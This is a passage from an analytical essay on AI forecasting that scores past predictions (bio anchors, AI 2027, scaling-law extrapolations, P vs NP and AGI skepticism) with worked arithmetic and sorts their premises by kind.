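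The Brier score, a common scoring rule for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, so they score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Experts gave it 8.6% and score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, though, as with Clarke's "probably" about ultra-intelligent machines.

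Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how independent they were. If the four AI outcomes in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If all four happened whenever the least likely one did, the chances would be 1 in 43 and 1 in 12. The second pair is probably closer to the truth, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

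The tournament results also count against Clarke's idea that people who expect too little lack courage, because the same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. If timidity explained their forecasts about AI, it should have made them cautious about carbon capture too.

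## Forecasts made by following trends in AI

Clarke's remedy for failures of nerve was to follow technical trends wherever they led. Several people have published numerical forecasts for AI by extending regular curves, so we can check how well the remedy works.

### How a scaling law works

The most useful of these curves are scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. For language models, the usual measure of performance is "loss", also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives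 0. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to reduce its loss on an enormous amount of text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported that loss falls as a power of the training computation:

L = k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (usually called "compute"), and k and α are constants that researchers measure. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − α × log C, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Equal distances on these axes represent equal multiples, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage.

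The numbers in the table below are invented. The middle column uses α = 0.05, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891. The last column assumes that the loss can never go below 0.5, because some text, such as a random password, is unpredictable however good the model is.

| Compute | Loss on a straight line | Loss with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
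| 10 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.806 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.740 |

Each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The third tenfold increase adds a hundred times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by less. The table also shows the risk of extrapolating. A forecaster who has seen only the first two rows can't tell the columns apart, but reaching a loss of 0.708 takes 1,000 units of compute in one and about 3,800 in the other.

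A scaling law contains no dates, so predicting a date requires forecasting how fast compute will grow. It also doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's loss figures that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

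### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive by asking when developers could afford enough compute to train it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she began by estimating how much computation a human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She then adjusted that figure for algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same result from less compute).

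Since nobody knew whether the brain was the right comparison, she took a weighted average of several such "anchors". One was all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution, which she estimated by counting only nematode worms. She estimated the supply of compute from trends in spending and chip prices, and projected that it would meet the requirement in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how this turned out. Much of it held up, since AI did improve mainly through more compute, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her worst error was in algorithmic progress. The review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 revision by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements:

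| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available for training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. These differences compound. The review puts the gap to be crossed at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year would cross it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in about 12. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the 22 years to 13. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

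Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a famous 2012 program had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7 times a year. She suspected that this was too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system nobody has built, and she lowered the rate to 1.3. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching the 2012 program was by then an easy task.

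If she had kept the study's figure, the same gap would have taken 18 years to close. Her discount therefore accounts for about four of the ten years between 22 and 12, and the lack of measurements on harder tasks accounts for about five. The discount somewhat resembles a failure of nerve, and the missing measurements resemble a failure of imagination. But her forecast was a date claim with probabilities, so it was neither under the four questions.

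A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected something closer to what Clarke meant by a moral failing. The commenter thought social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if algorithmic progress had come out faster. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that Cotra later moved her date to 2040, the direction in which opinion was moving, and that she attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation rather than events. Someone replied that the image study was the only usable one, so she'd had little room to choose. The commenter answered that her revision had changed about five other things, so she could have adjusted those instead. Outsiders can't settle this, but Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on and that many readers would want to change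 the figure, which is evidence against the suspicion.

Her more avoidable mistake was overconfidence. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observed that she had entered rates like this one as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the final answer look more certain than it was.

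Yudkowsky had objected for a different reason: he thought somebody would find a wholly new method and make the calculation irrelevant. This was in effect a warning against a failure of imagination. He was right that the date was too late, but rapid improvement in familiar methods was enough to make it wrong.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, used trends less formally. His 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" describes each year up to 2026 as if it had already happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the post's claims and found that most of the technical ones had held up but most of the political and cultural ones had not.

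More than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo predicted that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, then write "notes to self" while working on a problem, and then act as agents, alone and in teams. He expected AI revenue by 2023 to be high enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and he put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo counts all of these as correct. Kokotajlo also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological zones (one for a Christian coalition, for example), and chatbots that changed people's political opinions. He has since said he was "probably just wrong" about chatbots changing political opinions.

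Nardo thinks people like Kokotajlo had an advantage because they took graphs with logarithmic axes seriously "even if they sound sci-fi". That is almost exactly Clarke's advice. It didn't help Kokotajlo predict propaganda, because nobody had a long, regular series of propaganda measurements to extend. This also matches Wise's finding that people making forecasts before 1940 predicted the effects of technology less well than the technology itself. Nardo's list leaves out some of the post's claims, and Nardo writes as an admirer, so the list doesn't measure the post's overall accuracy.

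### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, is a more elaborate scenario informed by trend extrapolation and war games. In it, AI agents take over coding early in 2027, and their work on AI research leads to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, by the end of that year. Whatever its faults, this forecast was not a failure of nerve.

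Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, so progress that the scenario fitted into eight months took about a year. In July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

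The overall figure combines forecasts that differed widely in accuracy. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose only to 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Compute grew mostly as expected.

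The result also depends on the method of calculation. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

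The 65% figure applies to the scenario, and the authors' own forecasts were slower. They set the story around 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought AGI was much more likely to arrive long after 2027 than before it. A scenario built on the most likely year should therefore be too fast more often than not. It was still an overestimate, and readers who took the title as a prediction got a date by which the authors thought AGI would probably not have arrived.

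Others who expected a burst of progress in 2025 were disappointed too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that by August models might reach a time horizon of eight hours, meaning they could complete tasks of that length half the time. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Progress was about 50% faster than the old trend, though models were still far short of eight hours.

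In 2026 the same forecasters had to shorten their timelines. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters had expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

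In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI's contribution had multiplied the pace by 1.7 (about 2^0.8). That would put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the boldest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now expect AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

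The people who had overestimated progress in 2025 underestimated it in 2026, and temperament doesn't easily explain both errors. Their first forecast might still have been right, because the November evidence is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation of the speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't yet good enough, so Anthropic's may be the same change arriving later.

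Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the curves used in these forecasts. He compared the task lengths in AI 2027 with the lengths of tasks that AI completes, with 80% success, in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The lengths in AI 2027 were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. If the scenario's curve gave 2,000 hours, a working year, OpenAI's figure would be about 18 hours. So the curve could forecast benchmark results accurately and still be a poor forecast of what AI does at work.

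### When the trend itself changes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. AI progress has clearly sped up at least once in recent years. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The likely cause was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. But one of the four measures that Epoch AI checked, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up.

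*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anyone following loss would have missed this gain, because loss measures only pretraining.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers compare their loss figures and use them to set shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures.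 The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, until about 2030.

A break like this doesn't mean that the scaling law failed, because the law relates loss to compute, while METR's graph plots loss against dates. With α = 0.05, as in the invented example, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. That is a year and a half of growth at the 10.7 times a year in the table on biological anchors, so these assumptions can account for the steep fall but not for the flat stretch before 2026. The compute required is very sensitive to α. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute, which would help show whether the law held.

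gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a simple account of the flat stretch. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and then two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power came into use at once. If so, the steep line records a company catching up, and anyone who extends it will predict too much. The other possibility is that AI is now speeding up the research. Earlier in 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

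Part of the break could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI's figures do not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made between 2023 and 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has noted that two indexes of what models can do don't break from their trends when the loss does, so forecasts made by extending those indexes did not fail at that point. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

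Most forecasters who missed the break in the loss were not guilty of a failure of imagination, because they never said that pretraining could not speed up. Those who said in 2025 that pretraining had hit a wall come closest. If they meant that more compute would no longer lower the loss, the published scaling laws were evidence against them, and their mistake was a failure of nerve. If they meant that nobody would find better methods, it was a failure of imagination. On gw's account, however, OpenAI's researchers already knew some of the decisive facts and had not published them, much as Szilard kept his chain reaction secret from Rutherford's generation. Clarke's definition doesn't cover facts that only a competitor knows, and AI companies now keep many such facts to themselves.

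Following the curves kept these forecasters from assuming that progress was about to flatten out, an assumption that misled many of the LEAP panel. But they still had no way to choose between two curves or to know when one would bend. For example, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.7. Starting from a loss of 0.76, that would take nearly three years at the rate that held until February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since then.

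## Sorting claims about AI that are still undecided

The four-question rule can't give a verdict while a question is open, but a judge can still list a claim's premises and sort them into three kinds. Some are laws, including mathematical theorems. Others are measurements of current conditions, which go out of date. The rest are only statements that nobody knows a method, and a claim that depends on those could turn out to be a failure of imagination.

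### Is a proof of P ≠ NP close?

P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computation problems require, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch. Suppose somebody wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it only means looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships. But among three billion users the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would solve them all quickly. Most researchers think no such method exists (written P ≠ NP), but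 nobody has proved it.

Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Eight days earlier, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "in [his] bones" that a proof was not far off.

Both had just seen AI settle a simpler version of the problem. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers, a sum of products that each take one number from every row and column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes it easy to compute. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication alone takes at least about n^(k × (log n)^(1/3)) operations,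 where k is a constant. The exponent grows with n, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰.

Fortnow's forecast has four main premises, and he had set out the first three in June in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026):

| Fortnow's premise | Kind | What he would have to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating algorithms and "diagonalising" against them can't settle the question | Law (a theorem) | A way to combine these arguments with something the theorem doesn't cover |
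| Other lines of attack have stalled far short of general algorithms | Measurement (a record of attempts) | A way past the point where they stalled |
| Nobody has a viable approach | Absence of a known method | An approach |
| AI won't find the new techniques on its own | Absence of a known method | AI that can find them |

Diagonalising means building a problem that defeats every algorithm on a list, one after another. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions the theorem that limits this method. If every algorithm can consult a box that answers certain questions in a single step, then P = NP with some boxes and P ≠ NP with others. An argument that works whatever is in the box would give the same answer in both cases, so it can't settle whether P = NP.

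Overestimating how much a published theorem forbids is one way to commit a failure of nerve. Fortnow wrote in June that diagonalisation "will not work", but the theorem covers only arguments that ignore what is in the box. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalisation, after a difficult step that compresses the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks this ending gets them past another known obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, which blocks many other types of argument.

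Fortnow examined Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and concluded that it supplies no technique for ordinary computers. Circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than circuits that handle bits, so a task too hard for the first kind may be manageable for the second. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, nobody yet knows whether the result bears on P versus NP.

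Aaronson was more impressed by an OpenAI proof about multiplying tables of numbers, which appeared a day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n × n tables. OpenAI's models had already found a method that takes about n^(9/4), and they have now proved that no method can do better. Fortnow stresses that a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, some of them very strange. The new proof does this too, though only for methods built from arithmetic. Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. No program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop, and a reader of Fortnow's June post noted that the proof of this is short even though it also rules out infinitely many algorithms. Another reader answered that ruling out all algorithms is much easier than ruling out only the fast ones.

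The fourth premise has the worst recent record. In June Fortnow advised people not to bother with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, because he couldn't get an AI to verify even a trivial fact about P. Five months later both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with Lean versions. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that on 1 September he and Fortnow agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem for a while. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution a week later. In January Gasarch expected the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture in complexity theory, to take ten to twenty more years, but OpenAI's models proved it in October.

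In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalled saying in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and wrote that he "failed to imagine" it would find proofs itself within five years. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP. A reader of the December post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, a forecast for Fortnow's lifetime covers centuries of work, and people have solved many problems that had looked hopeless for centuries.

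"Not in my lifetime" is a date claim, so under the four questions it can't be either of Clarke's failures. "AI won't come up with the techniques on its own" is closer to an impossibility claim. If somebody soon proves P ≠ NP by extending November's methods, Fortnow will have misread published work. If the proof needs an idea nobody has had yet, he will have failed to imagine it. Clarke's labels separate a doubt that Fortnow could reduce by reading the new proofs closely, as he did, from one that reading can't remove. They don't measure how likely a proof is. Aaronson's forecast is harder to score because he gives no date. The day before, he had asked whether the proof would come tomorrow or in a year and answered, "Who the hell knows?"

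### Can current methods reach human-level AI?

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, lower than the chance of the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the American presidency in 2028. The news site Digg reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, provisionally at 65%.

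Bouchard and Legg mean different things by AGI. Bouchard requires a machine that matches people in reliability, originality, and how few examples it needs to learn something. Legg's minimal AGI can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. He expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034 on his timeline, so the two forecasts conflict less than the percentages suggest.

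Bouchard's case has six main premises, and several have changed since October 2025:

| Bouchard's premise | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models add little to real work | Measurement | Sales have soared, but there is still no large effect on the whole economy |
| They have never produced a new scientific insight | Measurement | False: they have proved major open conjectures |
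| They do badly as agents, and there is little data to train them on | Measurement | Out of date: by April they completed three-hour software tasks 80% of the time |
| Scaling brings diminishing gains | Measurement | Doubtful: OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February |
| They can't learn from a few examples as people do | Absence of a known method | Still largely true |
| Something better would take more than seven years to develop | Absence of a known method | Unknown |

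The fifth premise now matters most, and some of Bouchard's opponents accept it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, but he has also argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work.

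Legg's test would expose this weakness. He would count a system as minimal AGI only if it could do every typical human task and teams of people with full access to it couldn't find a weak spot in months of looking. A team would surely notice if most people could learn something in an hour and the machine couldn't. Legg's 65% therefore implies either that somebody will probably find a better learning method for machines within about a year, or that models can make up for the lack of one.

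Video games may soon provide a partial check. Bouchard suggested asking a model to play a game that has just come out, and expected it to fail. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year. Erdil is not an extreme optimist. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

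The sixth premise started an argument in the comments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what Bouchard would have made of a forecast in 2018 that an approach known from a paper or two would, within seven years, pass PhD exams in every field and solve Olympiad problems. The forecast would have sounded absurd, but it came true. Bouchard answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example shows a new approach taking longer than that to reach AGI. That is a fair reply, and Byrnes also picked the one obscure idea of 2018 that took over the field, when most stayed obscure. But he was only arguing for wider error bars, and one such case is strong evidence against a figure below 0.1%.

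Bouchard's headline forecast is a date claim, so under the rule it would be neither a failure of nerve nor a failure of imagination. It rests on the claim that language models won't scale to AGI, which rules out one method. If more training of familiar kinds turns out to be enough, Bouchard will have misread published trends. If somebody adds a new way of learning, Bouchard will have been right about the models of 2025, and people will argue about whether the new system is still a language model. Listing the premises instead of choosing a label avoids having to settle that argument.

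### Will electricity, chips or data run out?

Bouchard also cites Epoch AI's estimates that language models will run out of new text to train on around 2028 and that growth in computing will slow, mainly because of its cost. Unlike the other claims, these are about measurable quantities. Electricity is a convenient example.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations was roughly the largest of 2024. Chips of the time did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew about 1,400 watts each, including their share of the server and cooling, which gives 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate the run needs about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ joules, or an average of 20 megawatts over 100 days.

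Training compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If chips get 1.4 times as efficient each year (an assumption, but close to the recent rate), the power needed for the largest run grows by a factor of 3.6 / 1.4, or about 2.6, a year. The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

| Year | Power for the largest training run | Share of American consumption |
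|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 megawatts | 0.004% |
| 2026 | 130 megawatts | 0.03% |
| 2028 | 0.9 gigawatts | 0.2% |
| 2030 | 6 gigawatts | 1% |
| 2032 | 38 gigawatts | 8% |
| 2034 | 250 gigawatts | 50% |

The growth can't continue at this rate for ten years. It would probably slow well before 2034, because companies also need power to run their models and do experiments, and new power stations take years to build. A sceptic who says so is relying on arithmetic and a few measurements. Longer training runs or several sites working together would delay the slowdown by a year or two.

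But the claim that *progress* will then stop also assumes that a given result will always take the same amount of compute. Published measurements contradict this, since algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3-fold a year. If power stopped growing altogether in 2030, better chips would still increase compute 1.4-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 1.4 × 3, or 4.2-fold, a year instead of 3.6 × 3, or 10.8-fold. A tenfold gain would take about 19 months instead of 12.

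That calculation may be too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which a power shortage would also limit. If algorithmic progress fell to 1.3 times a year, effective compute would grow only about 1.8 times a year, and a tenfold gain would take nearly four years. So a power limit could slow progress a great deal without ending it. Nobody has measured how much algorithmic progress depends on increasing compute.

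The limit set by physical law is much further away. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The assumed chip uses about a billion times that for each operation, so even if an operation has to erase a thousand bits, there is room for a millionfold improvement. The brain's efficiency suggests that at least some of that improvement is achievable. Bouchard mentions a common estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which on its 20 watts or so would make it some 175,000 times as efficient as the chip. Bouchard also mentions a far more pessimistic estimate, that matching a brain would take at least 300 times as much electricity as the United States uses. Imitating a brain on today's machines could take that much, but intelligence can't require it, because brains run on about 20 watts.

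A sceptic who concludes from the power shortage that AI progress will end makes the same kind of mistake Bickerton made about the Moon. The energy calculation is right, but the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption. If the sceptic claims that progress will stop for good, this is a failure of nerve, but finding the assumption is more useful than applying that label.

### Brooks's objection about magic

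Anyone can answer a sceptic in these disputes by saying that somebody may discover a new method. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, criticised this sort of argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Starting from Clarke's third law, he argues that if a future technology is so far from anything we understand that it looks like magic, we don't know its limits, so nobody can refute claims about it. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not have worked out that it needs recharging. Bouchard made a similar complaint against Byrnes, that scenarios built on speculative future science are hard to argue with.

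Brooks is right that "somebody may find a way" is no reason to expect AGI, because people could say the same of faster-than-light travel. The claim doesn't include a probability. A forecaster can instead state a probability, which may be small, that unknown methods will produce AGI, so that others can dispute it.

Bouchard is a little more than 95% confident that the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 0.1%. Take the confidence as exactly 95%, and suppose that AGI has a 20% chance if the argument is unsound. Then the formula for doubtful arguments gives 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1.1%, more than ten times the stated limit. To keep the total at 0.1%, the chance of AGI would have to be no more than 2% even if the whole argument was wrong. Somebody might be able to defend that 2%, but it needs a separate argument. A forecast of 1% is still very sceptical.

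A stated reserve can also change with the evidence. Aaronson was 97% confident that P ≠ NP (odds of 32 to 1). He went down to 95% (19 to 1) after AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that some NP problems take exponentially long to solve. He went back up to 96% (24 to 1) after the VP ≠ VNP result. The remaining 4% leaves room for an algorithm nobody has found.

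Forecasters can be held to such numbers. Todd could later explain that his 7% for a Millennium-type solution was so far off because he had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", a phrase with no number to correct. Forecasts can be checked more strictly over many claims. A forecaster who reserves 2% on each of 200 unrelated "no known method" claims should expect about four of them to fail, so if twenty fail, the reserve was far too small.

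Part of Brooks's objection still holds, because nobody can calculate the chance that an unknown method exists. The 20% above is a judgement, and an enthusiast could put it at 90%. The kind of premise a claim rests on gives some guidance. A claim based on the conservation of energy needs almost no reserve, while one based on a year-old measurement of what language models can't do needs a large one. With Bouchard's 5% chance of an unsound argument, even 90% would raise the forecast only to about 4.6%.
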